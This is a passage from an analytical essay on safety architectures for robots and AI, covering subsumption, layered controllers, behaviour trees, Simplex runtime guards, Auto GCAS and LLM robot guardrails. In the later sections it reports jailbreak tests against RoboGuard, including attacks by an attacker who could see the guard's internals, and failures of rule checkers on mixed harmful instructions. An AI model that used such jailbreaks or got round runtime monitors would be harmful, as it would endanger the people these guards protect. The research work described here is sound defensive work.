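If the detour module failed and kept sending "left", the robot would head for the side wall, but the stopping module would still halt it because nothing suppresses its wire. Designers sometimes do suppress such a wire. In an earlier memo with the same title, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1985) described a level 2 module that halted the robot and blocked several paths in the lower layers while the sensors settled. He noted that the robot could not avoid approaching objects for two seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per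 second covers 2.8 metres in that time. The 1986 version blocks only the wandering at this stage and leaves Runaway active.

The claim that engineers can debug a lower layer once and rely on it afterwards needs qualification, because a later layer can disconnect a lower one whose code has not changed. Engineers therefore have to re-examine the safety case for a lower layer each time they add a wire into it.

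### The world as its own model

By 1991 Brooks had turned the design into an argument against much of symbolic AI. He had worked on symbolic planning and geometric models himself in the early 1980s. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him on why he changed his mind. An insect can fly and navigate with only a hundred thousand neurons, he reasoned, so it cannot be doing the complex symbolic mathematics his own programs required.

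Brooks argued instead that it is "better to use the world as its own model". A stored model takes time to build and immediately starts to go out of date. A robot that can look again whenever it needs a fact has no reason to store it. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks proposed building an intelligent system from parallel "activity producers", each of which interacts directly with the world through sensing and action.

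Brooks supported this with the history of evolution. Life took about 3.5 billion years to develop the ability to move about and react, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and reacting are the hard part, and that researchers were spending too much effort on language and reasoning.

His position was less absolute than the title suggests. He called representation the wrong unit for building "the bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems, which leaves room for it elsewhere. As Jordanous reports, he later protested that critics had misread him. He rejected complete, objective models of the world and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed partial models.

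The weak point Gat identifies is that a robot can consult the world only through its sensors. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away at an angle, so that no echo returns and the robot stops detecting the wall. A robot that remembered the wall from a moment earlier could conclude that it was probably still there, but a purely reactive robot may drive into it.

Removing memory thus keeps a machine from acting on outdated information in a world model, a failure that a later section examines, but the machine can then act wrongly when its sensors miss something. Which hazard is worse depends on the sensors and the setting. If the delivery robot works among glass partitions, some short-lived memory is probably safer than none.

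### Blindsight and nesting gulls

Harper thought biology favoured Brooks. His main example was blindsight, in which people with brain damage cannot recognise objects by sight and consider themselves blind. They may still flinch from something that suddenly appears in front of them, but cannot explain how.

Harper reasoned that if the brain kept one central model of the world, the brain damage that causes blindsight would either weaken sight for every task or destroy it entirely. Since blindsight affects some tasks and spares others, he concluded that the brain has no such model, and that separate centres each do all the processing for their own task. He also cited animal studies, including studies of nesting gulls, whose behaviour researchers had described as a layered hierarchy of reflexes.

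Brooks similarly wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), on which Harper relied, that his approach had more in common with biological systems than with what people usually call AI. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney provided independent support for part of this claim in *Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates* (1999), which reviewed work in neuroscience and animal behaviour and described parallels between subsumption and the layered control systems of vertebrate brains.

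But blindsight supports a weaker conclusion than the one Harper drew. It shows that some visual reactions can bypass the pathway that people use to recognise things. A brain could have such fast routes and also maintain a detailed model for other purposes. Harper's two alternatives leave out this third one, which fits the symptoms equally well. People with blindsight are also severely disabled, so they must have depended heavily on whatever they have lost.

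Even a correct account of the brain would not amount to a design rule. Natural selection works on animals that must grow from a single cell, run on very little energy and inherit most of their structure from their ancestors. Engineers have none of these constraints, but they must satisfy regulators, who will not approve an aircraft merely because most aircraft of that type survive. Evolution has no such requirement, since a population of gulls can thrive even if many chicks die.

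Biology is a good source of ideas to test. Harper described work by Randall Beer, who modelled an insect's control system with neuron-like elements that excite or inhibit one another. The simulated insect walked with the three-legged stepping pattern of real insects, and Beer later reproduced it in a six-legged machine. Harper held that a theory of intelligent behaviour is acceptable only while it survives attempts to refute it. The summary of his doctoral thesis, in *Chris Harper's Qualifications*, goes further and calls inductive inference, which generalises from observations, unsuitable for safety-related applications, and by that standard observations of gulls and patients cannot justify trusting a machine.

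### What attracts safety engineers

The engineering reasons are stronger. First, the modules do not have to wait for one another. Conventional control software usually runs many tasks on one processor and needs an operating system to schedule them and protect their shared data. Harper considered doing without this operating system one of the main attractions for safety-critical work, because an assessor no longer has to show that it is free of faults.

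The parts can also be very simple. Brooks expected to fit many modules on one chip and to replace their small programs with comparators, selectors and adders. Harper suggested that designers who used plain logic gates could specify the rules in propositional logic, the simplest kind, and check the design against them rigorously. Harper and Winfield, in *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications* (2006), argued that a simpler design allows deeper analysis of failures and may make the system more reliable.

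Priority switches also make it easier to trace the fault behind an accident. One module controls each actuator at any moment, and a log of the switches would record which one. If the delivery robot hit somebody at 0.7 seconds, the investigator would know from the log that the detour module had set the course, and could examine its one condition and one rule. In a sense-model-plan-act robot, the fault might lie in any of the stages.

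These advantages apply mostly to individual modules, but hazards often arise from interactions between modules. Suppose the detour module steers left around one person, and the steering module then steers into the path of another. Both modules have followed their rules. The fault may lie in the one-second setting on the wire, which is part of neither module, or in the designer's failure to consider that two people might be present.

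The lack of synchronisation also makes the system harder to analyse, because an analyst cannot rule out any combination of module states without an argument. If the six modules of Brooks's level 0 have up to eight states each, the layer can be in as many as 8⁶, or 262,144, combinations, before counting timers and stored data. With forty such modules the number is about 10³⁶. Connell's near-reflexive modules help, since a module that stores nothing contributes no states, but they do not remove the problem, because the timers on the suppression wires still have states. Harper hoped that proofs of stability would cover the behaviour of the whole system, and a later section examines them.

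### Hours of wandering

The experimental record begins with the robot in Brooks's 1986 paper. The robot was about 17 inches across and did most of its computing on a separate machine, connected by radio. It wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, though Brooks added that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". With only level 0 running, it sat in open space until somebody came near, and two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

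With level 2 running, a sonar error sometimes gave the robot a goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then nearly cancelled, and the robot stopped. Another module detected that the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a search for a new goal. The robot had no way to diagnose its mistake, but it resumed work. This robustness is useful, though a few hours of operation among cooperative colleagues is very little evidence about safety.

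### Herbert

Connell's robot Herbert was the most ambitious of the series. Its job was to find empty drink cans in the MIT offices, pick them up with an arm and take them away. Harper called it the most sophisticated achievement of the subsumption architecture. Nobody simplified the offices for it, and it avoided the people who walked in and out at random. Someone could even hand it a can. According to the reports Harper had read, it had none of the problems typical of sense-model-plan-act robots.

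Gat, who worked on robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a much less favourable account. He found Herbert's abilities impressive but the robot "very unreliable", and says there is no record of it ever completing the whole task without a fault. He also says no later subsumption robot had matched it, which suggested to him that the method had reached its limit.

Connell's thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989), introduces Herbert as a working robot that collects and returns cans in an unmodified office with people moving about. Herbert had more than 40 behaviours spread over 24 processors. That summary supports Harper's account of the setting and the task, but it gives no success rate, which leaves Gat's objection unanswered.

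The two accounts are largely compatible, since a robot can avoid every person in the building and still drop the can. Harper claims that Herbert did not freeze while revising a plan, or drive into things because its model was out of date. Gat claims that it seldom, if ever, completed a job. In the terms introduced earlier, Harper's anecdotes bear on Herbert's safety, and Gat's evidence counts against its liveness. Neither account gives the number of collisions per hour of operation, the figure a safety engineer would ask for first.

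### Tooth and Rocky III

Gat compared Herbert with two robots controlled by his own group's methods. Tooth, completed in 1989, was 30 centimetres long and ran on two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Rocky III did a similar task outdoors a year later. According to Gat, both ran many dozens of trials without failing.

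Their software also had layers, but a higher layer gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their output. In the delivery robot, a detour layer would send the avoidance layer a preferred direction, and the avoidance layer would still set the final command. This keeps the tested lower layer in control of the wheels, which removes the danger in Brooks's two-second gap.

The comparison cannot show that advice is better than suppression, because the tasks differed. Gat acknowledged that Herbert was much more ambitious and had to find its cans with a laser vision system, whereas Tooth needed only simple sensors. He also had a stake in the result. Dozens of successes are also weak evidence of reliability. If a robot completes 60 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, since a robot that fails 5% of the time has about a 4.6% chance of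 completing all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). That rate would be excellent for a research robot in 1990 but far too high for a train brake.

Neither robot could take on a new task unless somebody rewrote its program. This limitation led Gat and others to the three-layer designs that the next section describes.

### Vacuum cleaners and bomb disposal

Brooks co-founded iRobot in 1990, and its Roomba vacuum cleaner, launched in 2002, brought reactive control into millions of homes. The early models had no map. They bounced off furniture, followed walls and spiralled over open floor, while downward-facing sensors kept them from driving off stairs. They are good evidence that simple behaviours can do a useful job for years in cluttered rooms that no engineer has seen.

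iRobot's products are poor evidence about safety-critical control. A Roomba is light and slow, and it can bump into somebody's foot without hurting them, so its makers never had to show that it would avoid all contact. The company also moved away from a mapless design in 2015, when it introduced a Roomba that used a camera to build a map so that it could clean in orderly rows. PackBot, the bomb-disposal robot that iRobot sold to armed forces, works in far more dangerous places, but a human operator makes most of its decisions.

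### How separate are the modules?

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tried the subsumption architecture and reported in 1991 that its most important problem was poor modularity. In the passage Gat quotes, they explain that upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so designers cannot develop the layers independently. A small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, could mean redesigning the whole controller.

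If this is right, it undermines the main attraction of behaviour-based control for safety engineers. An assessor who approved the delivery robot's avoidance layer last year would have to reassess everything after a change of tyres. Connell's version partly avoids this problem because its modules compete only at their outputs, so the detour module could still work after the steering module was rewritten. But its one-second setting would no longer be right if the robot's speed changed, because at half the speed the robot would move only half as far aside.

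Hartley and Pipitone also doubted that modules could coordinate by observing each other's effects on the world, as Brooks proposed, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. For example, a delivery robot facing a closed door should call for someone to open it, or wait if it has already called. Its range-finder gives the same reading in both cases, so some part of the robot has to remember whether it has called.

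Their last complaint was that sometimes "the low level should override higher levels". The delivery robot's stopping module, for example, is in the lowest layer but must override everything else. The separate halt wire lets it do so, and Brooks's own level 0 has one. But this protection depends on the designer's decision to leave that wire alone, and the general rule that higher layers override lower ones does not guarantee it.

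### Can it scale?

In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but denied that this could hold all the way up to human abilities. He argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or are much easier to compute with them. *Brooks*, a set of university course notes on the 1991 paper, gives memory, reasoning and learning by being told as examples of abilities that require concepts, and therefore representations.

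This objection is convincing against a theory of all intelligence but weaker against Harper's proposal, because a safety-critical machine need not be clever. The delivery robot can stop for a person without having the concept of a person, but it does need something like concepts to obey an instruction such as "keep away from the children's ward until four o'clock", which refers to a place it cannot sense and a future time.

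John Tsotsos raised a different objection in *Behaviorist Intelligence and the Scaling Problem* (1995). Any robot that acts on what it sees has to find the relevant part of the image. Without a description of its target, it may have to consider arbitrary groups of pixels. An image of n pixels contains 2ⁿ such groups, which is 1,024 for ten pixels and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Tsotsos showed that this unguided search is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a practical time as images grow. Knowing the target makes the search far easier, but he argued that a strict reading of Brooks forbids the robot from having that knowledge.

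The result applies to that strict reading. Herbert's can-finding behaviours worked because Connell had built the shape of a can into them, and Brooks later explicitly allowed partial models. An engineer can do the same for any target that can be specified in advance. The difficulty returns when the list of relevant objects is long and open-ended, as it is for a car in city traffic, and each new kind of object needs another hand-built detector.

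Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied to Brooks differently in *Situated Action* (1993), arguing that his robots are symbol systems after all. In their view, sensors produce internal patterns that stand for things outside, the modules process these patterns, and the results determine the robot's movements. Brooks's own description offers evidence for this. Sonar maintains a map of obstacles, Avoid receives a message that stands for a heading, and the modules can store data structures in Lisp, the programming language favoured by symbolic AI researchers.

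Brooks could answer that he had rejected symbols only in a narrower sense, as tokens whose meaning a central reasoner can use for any purpose. If every internal signal counts as a symbol, a thermostat is also a symbol system, and it is hard to see what observation could refute Simon and Newell's hypothesis, which they had offered as an empirical one.

For safety, how a stored signal is classified matters less than how long it can remain in use after the world has changed and whether an investigator can tell what it stood for. New echoes keep replacing the sonar map, so outdated readings don't stay in use for long. A remembered instruction about the children's ward has to last for hours, and a robot that follows it needs some of the machinery that Brooks had hoped to leave out. *Safety control architecture for personal robots*, a later paper by Woodman, Winfield, Harper and colleagues, describes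 a mixed design of this kind, with safe operation in one part of the controller and the coordination of tasks in another.

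## The case for combining the two in layers

A robot instructed to keep away from the children's ward until four o'clock may have to keep that instruction in memory for hours, yet it must also brake within a fraction of a second if a child runs in front of it. Around 1990, at least three research groups concluded that one machine could do both if engineers split its software into layers that run at different speeds. Gat worked on one of these designs. Connell, who had built the can-collecting robot Herbert, arrived at a similar design with subsumption as its middle layer.

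### Three layers, sorted by memory

Gat explains the agreement by how algorithms handle stored information. Stored plans and maps can go out of date, but a program that stores nothing depends entirely on its sensors. He therefore sorted algorithms into those that store no state, those that remember the past and those that predict the future, and gave each group its own layer.

| Layer | What it stores | Speed | Its job in the delivery robot |
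|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | almost nothing | short, fixed cycle | stops for people, steers, follows walls |
| Sequencer | what has happened so far | fast, but with no strict deadline | calls for someone to open a door, then waits |
| Deliberator | predictions, such as plans | may take many seconds | finds a route that avoids the ward |

The layers run as separate processes, so the robot can keep moving while the planner runs. Gat reasoned that if planning were fast enough relative to changes in the surroundings, the controller could do it itself, and the design would revert to sense-model-plan-act. He found that nobody could build such a fast planner for realistic settings in the 1990s. Because he based the three layers on experience with robots rather than on a theory, the boundaries between them could shift as computers get faster.

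Each pass through the controller's code must take a short, bounded time. Any state it stores must normally expire after a fixed period, which limits how long an error can last. The controller must also "fail cognizantly", meaning it detects its own failures so that the other layers can respond. Gat thought that no algorithm could run on a real robot without ever failing, but that algorithms could be written to detect every failure.

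The wall-following code on Gat's robot Alfred illustrates these rules. If Alfred turned too far towards a wall, the sonar pulse bounced away and the wall seemed to vanish. The code rejected any reading much longer than the last known distance and turned the robot back to the heading where it last got a good reading. After two metres without a good reading, Alfred stopped.

Gat's rule addresses silent faults in Connell's colony, but a controller can detect only failures that show up in its sensor readings. Alfred's code worked because a wall that suddenly vanishes is suspicious. A glass partition that never returned an echo would look like open floor, and the controller would have no failure to report.

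At a robot contest in 1993, Alfred came second at escaping from a furnished office. It was also the only robot to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it, although somebody had to tell it when the pot was near. One person wrote all its contest code in three days. This is good evidence that layers make a capable robot easier to program, but the contest did not measure how often such a robot would hit people.

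### Translating one approach into the other

The two traditions also overlap more than their disputes suggest. In *Logic-Based Subsumption Architecture*, Amir and Maynard-Reid (1999) rebuilt Brooks's design from symbolic parts. They described each layer in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and gave it its own theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from such statements. Lower layers make default assumptions and withdraw them when a higher layer's conclusions contradict them.

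In the delivery robot, the avoidance layer might assume that no other layer is directing the robot anywhere. Once the steering layer concludes that the destination is ahead, the avoidance layer drops this assumption and derives a different command. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Amir and Maynard-Reid used circumscription, a technique that assumes there are no more exceptions to a rule than the known facts require.

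They ran the system on a Nomad 200 mobile robot and found that theorem provers for full first-order logic could control it. However, no procedure for first-order logic finishes on every question. To satisfy Gat's bounded-time rule, an engineer would have to set a time limit and specify what the robot does when a prover reaches it.

Behaviour trees provide a translation in the other direction. Game programmers invented them because large state machines had become hard to modify. Each state in such a machine contains the rules for moving to other states, so 20 states can have up to 20², or 400, transitions. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, define a behaviour tree as a controller, which selects an action, together with a function that returns "success", "failure" or "running". Two operations combine small trees into larger ones:

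- **Sequence(A, B)** runs B if A returns "success", and otherwise runs A.
- **Fallback(A, B)** runs B if A returns "failure", and otherwise runs A.

A module needs to return only its own status, and the tree above it determines what runs next. Every connection therefore includes the failure detection that Gat called for.

In *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) showed that a single Fallback can reproduce the priorities in a subsumption robot. Each behaviour returns "running" when it needs the actuators and "failure" when it does not. The delivery robot's controller becomes Fallback(stop, detour, steer). When nobody is close, the stopping module returns "failure" and control passes to the detour module, then to the steering module if no detour is needed.

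Behaviour trees generalise subsumption in this sense, but priorities are only part of a subsumption robot. In *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021) proved that behaviour trees cannot in general imitate a state machine unless they can store extra variables, in which case the two are equally expressive. The delivery robot's detour needs this kind of memory, because its command suppresses the steering module for one second. Without the timer, the detour module would return "failure" as soon as the robot had turned away from the person. The steering module would then turn it back towards the person, and the robot would keep switching between the two headings. An engineer can add a timer, but Biggar and colleagues argue that stored variables make a tree harder to read.

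Readability is useful after an accident. In Ögren and Sprague's example, a robot moves towards an object to get close enough to grip it, and grips it to put it where it belongs. An operator can read these reasons from the branches of the behaviour tree, much as a doctor could read the rules that MYCIN had applied. Each tradition can largely reproduce the other's behaviour, so an engineer can choose between them for each layer on practical grounds, such as how quickly the software responds and how easily people can check it.

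### A simple guard for a complex controller

Dividing a control system also helps safety engineers when one part is too complex to verify. They can add a runtime guard, a simple, checked component that monitors the complex part and overrides it near a hazard. Harper's advice to put interlocks around AI was an early version of this idea. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three parts. A high-performance controller does the work but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller does something simple, such as stopping. A monitor selects which of them controls the machine.

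The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for it to succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *Certified Control* (2021) defines the recovery region as the set of states from which the safe controller can always keep the machine out of danger. The monitor switches when the machine reaches the boundary of this region.

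Suppose the delivery robot now travels at 2 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second, and 0.2 seconds pass between the monitor's command and the start of braking. The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a = 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 m,

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking. If the nearest obstacle ahead is 2.5 metres away, the monitor leaves the main controller in charge. At 2.4 metres, it disconnects the main controller and applies the brakes.

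A real guard would need a margin. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the threshold rises to 2.6 metres. Stopping half a metre short of a person raises it to 3.1 metres. The conditions matter even more:

| Conditions | Distance closed before braking | Distance closed while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, dry floor | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 2.4 m |
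| 1 m/s, dry floor | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 m/s, wet floor that halves the braking | 0.4 m | 4.0 m | 4.4 m |
| 2 m/s, dry floor, person approaching at 1.4 m/s | 0.7 m | 4.8 m | 5.5 m |

If the guard is designed for a dry floor and the floor is wet, the robot will still be moving at about 1.4 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. Any proof that the guard works therefore depends on assumptions about brakes, floors and how people walk.

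The switching rule does not refer to the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace or retrain that controller without verifying the guard again, and that a more complex controller does not make the guard harder to verify. They still regard a guard as a way to increase confidence in a system, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

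Some machines, such as fixed-wing aircraft, cannot simply stop. For these aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in safe circles as a fallback. This partly answers Rushby's point that flight control has no safe alternative to normal service, although the aircraft must still be able to fly the circles.

The fallback may also be too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented every collision.

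### The record of an automatic pull-up

The best evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a guard on aircraft flown by human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues describe, Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

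The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The crashes it is meant to prevent, in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, account for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

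These saves are strong evidence that a guard can prevent accidents that the main controller, in this case an unconscious person, would have caused. But the counts come from the organisations that developed the system, and they leave out false activations and crashes that it failed to prevent. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths is a claim about capability, not an observed rate. The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to locate because it stays still and engineers can store a map of it, which they cannot do for the future positions of people around a delivery robot.

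### Rule checkers for robots that learn

A stopping rule is not enough for a robot that takes orders in ordinary language. Carrying a knife to a kitchen drawer is fine, but carrying it towards a person may not be, and the two plans can involve identical movements. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guard called RoboGuard that checks the plans of a language model against symbolic rules. It works in three steps:

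1. An engineer writes general rules in advance, such as "do not harm humans".
2. A second language model, which never receives the user's instruction, applies these rules to a current map of objects and places. It writes specific rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". One rule might be that the robot must always stay out of region 3.
3. A conventional program turns the rules into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan breaks a rule, the program replaces it with one that complies.

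Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. In simulation, the most effective attack made the unguarded planner produce a harmful plan 92.3% of the time. RoboGuard reduced the rate to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks. When the attacker could inspect RoboGuard's internal workings, the rate rose to 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every attack.

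They also proved that the last step always enforces the rules it receives. The remaining failures occurred because the language model wrote the wrong rules, for instance by overlooking that a hammer can be a weapon. The proof does not cover such mistakes, so the guard's safety still depends partly on a learned model.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) later exposed this weakness with 97 long instructions, most of which mixed harmless tasks with a dangerous one. A correct response carries out the harmless tasks and refuses the rest. RoboGuard responded correctly to 16% of the instructions, and another checker, SafePlan, to 20%. One instruction would have left an oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote a rule that forbade the robot from switching the oven off, so RoboGuard approved the dangerous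 plan.

Most of the failures were of liveness, not safety. RoboGuard let the harmful part through in 9% of cases, and in about three-quarters it prevented the harm but did not complete the legitimate tasks. Taheri and colleagues' own system, RuleGraph, checks each part of an instruction separately and rechecks the plan at several later stages. On this test, which its designers wrote, it allowed no harm and handled 84% of the instructions correctly. However, it relies on language models for most of its safety judgements, so it has no proof like RoboGuard's.

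Other guards correct a learned robot controller's movements directly. *VLSA* (2025) presents AEGIS, a safety layer for models that convert camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot actions. At each step, AEGIS uses a barrier function (explained in a later section) to keep the robot clear of obstacles while changing the model's output as little as possible. With AEGIS, the robot avoided more collisions and completed more tasks than with the baseline controllers. Avoiding collisions may help it complete tasks because a robot that hits an obstacle in a cluttered space can get stuck.

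*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) improved on AEGIS in both respects by also guiding the robot back towards its task after a correction. Without this guidance, a robot could dodge a cup on the table and then have no good way to reach the plate behind it. Both layers need to know where the obstacles are, so they cannot protect anything the robot fails to detect.

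### Limits on a prescribing AI

An engineer can also guard a system by limiting the actions it can take. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. Physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000.

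According to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*, the AI checks each patient against rules that clinicians wrote and regulators approved, and sends cases outside the rules to a human. Physicians still set the initial treatment plan. The AI also logs every decision, as Fox had recommended for symbolic advisers.

An AI that issued new prescriptions would need a different limit. Suppose it could treat only acne, and only with creams from a short list. Like one of Rushby's minimum requirements, the list would limit how bad a prescription could be, however badly the AI reasoned. But it could not ensure that the patient had acne. If the AI mistook another disease for acne, every treatment on the list might be wrong, and the patient might go without the right one. This would be a mild version of the problem Brooks saw in MYCIN. A staged review like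 Utah's might catch such mistakes, but a run of 250 good decisions could not rule out uncommon mistakes, just as Tooth's dozens of faultless trials could not.

### Where the layers meet

Layers introduce faults of their own, such as stale plans. In Gat's design, the robot may switch behaviours several times while the deliberator is still working. If the deliberator takes three seconds, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels six metres in that time, and an instruction to take the next door on the left may then refer to the wrong door. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase a robot that has made a wrong turn and press its stop button. One remedy is to attach a condition to each step, such as the number on the door, so that the sequencer can detect a mismatch and request a new plan.

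Engineers also have to decide which layer takes priority. Gat put a safety rule at the bottom of Alfred's software that always ran and could slow or stop the robot whatever the upper layers were doing. Auto GCAS similarly acts without the pilot's consent, but Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it. A pilot who is deliberately flying low may have a good reason to do so, and an unconscious pilot stays protected because they cannot use the override. However, a conscious pilot who is disoriented and wrongly believes that the system is at fault can also override it, and then it gives no protection.

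Two guards can also conflict. An aircraft that pulls up to avoid a hillside may climb into the path of another aircraft. Weber reports that the Auto GCAS team has developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions and has combined it with Auto GCAS into one system. An engineer who adds a guard for each hazard must therefore analyse what happens when several hazards occur together.

A guard that intervenes too often causes different problems. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that recharges whenever its battery drops to 20%. It charges to just above 20%, returns to work, drops back to 20% and starts charging again. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. The remedy is a separate release threshold, so that the robot charges to 100% before it resumes work.

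The delivery robot's guard can chatter too. Its safe limit is based on braking of 1 m/s², but the real brakes may achieve 1.5 m/s². In that case, after an intervention at 2.4 metres, the robot will be back within the safe limit by the time it has slowed to just under 1.5 m/s. If the guard releases control at that point, the main controller accelerates, the guard brakes again and the robot moves towards the person in jerks. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish such an unlatched guard from a latched one, which stays in control until a stated release condition holds. Alfred's safety rule was similar to a latched guard in that any obstacle could slow the robot at once, but only a series of clear readings let it speed up again.

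Cautious assumptions also have drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching checks that need little computation become overcautious when the mathematics behind them covers only a small safe region. A guard that always assumed a wet floor and an approaching person would stop the delivery robot in almost any corridor. The robot's owners might then switch off the guard as a nuisance, which would create a hazard.

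### Does good architecture spare us from assuring the AI?

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL), that making an AI transparent and predictable enough to assure often limits what it can do. They prefer to treat it as a black box inside a system that stops its failures from becoming dangerous. The AI could then keep learning in service. If they are right, Frith's worry in 2000 that a test applies only to the version tested would matter much less, because the safety argument would not depend on testing the AI.

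Winther and Fredriksen consider two ways of adding AI to an existing plant. In the easier case, the plant already has an independent safety system, like the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The AI takes over ordinary control, and a monitor returns control to the old software if the AI performs badly. The new safety argument has to show only that these additions cannot interfere with the safety system. They class any unnecessary shutdowns as a reliability problem rather than a safety one.

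This argument is persuasive, but it leaves out how often the AI relies on the safety system. Suppose that system fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the plant needs it once a year under the old software, the safety system will fail on average once in 1,000 years. If the plant needs it once a day under the AI, it will fail about once in 2.7 years, even though the safety system is unchanged. The monitor and the old software can make it needed less often, but engineers then need evidence of how often the AI and the monitor together let the plant reach a dangerous state.

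In the harder case, the plant has no separate safety system, and the monitor and the old software must keep it safe. Winther and Fredriksen require engineers to show that:

- the monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant enters an unsafe state;
- the old software can then avoid that state;
- neither the AI nor the monitor can prevent the old software from doing so.

Proponents of layering accept that it works only if the plant changes slowly enough for the switch between layers to happen in time. A tank that takes ten minutes to overheat is a good candidate, but a car that meets a cyclist at a junction may not be.

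Outside a factory, the most demanding requirement is that the monitor detect trouble. A thermometer can measure a tank's temperature, but no instrument that simple reliably detects a person. If the delivery robot's guard can detect people only within 3 metres, and they may walk towards it at 1.4 m/s, the robot must keep below about 1.2 m/s to stop in time. At a blind corner where somebody may appear one metre away, the limit falls to 0.4 m/s. To apply that lower limit, the guard must also detect that it is approaching a corner, either by using a map or by recognising the corner itself.

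Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could avoid collisions with radar or laser sensors and simple rules, leaving AI to make the ride smoother. Such rules can work well when the object ahead is another vehicle. On a city street, the collision-avoidance system would also have to distinguish a child from a drifting plastic bag. If it brakes hard for both, it will stop the car needlessly and may cause a rear-end collision. If it uses a neural network to tell them apart, engineers have to assure the network's safety, which the layered design was meant to make unnecessary.

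## The case for learned models that reason and act

If a car's collision-avoidance system needs a neural network to tell a child from a plastic bag, a trained component already makes a life-or-death decision. Some researchers conclude that the rest of the system should be learned too. They think one or two learned models can do both the reasoning that Harper assigned to symbolic systems and the reacting that he assigned to behaviour modules.

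### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to computing power getting steadily cheaper. Researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay fixed, so they write human knowledge into their programs to get better results soon. A little later much more computing power arrives, and general methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones. In chess, for example, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs that relied on knowledge of the game, as Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* (2026) recounts.

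The lesson counts against both of Harper's traditions. People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, and Connell built the shape of a drink can into Herbert, so a faster computer would not improve either system.

But Sutton named two methods that benefit from more computation, learning and search, and Newell and Simon thought symbol systems solve problems by search. Sutton's argument is against hand-written knowledge, so it need not count against a symbolic program that searches well. He also compares methods by their performance over decades. An engineer certifying a train brake needs a limit on how badly it can behave, which the method with the best average performance may not provide.

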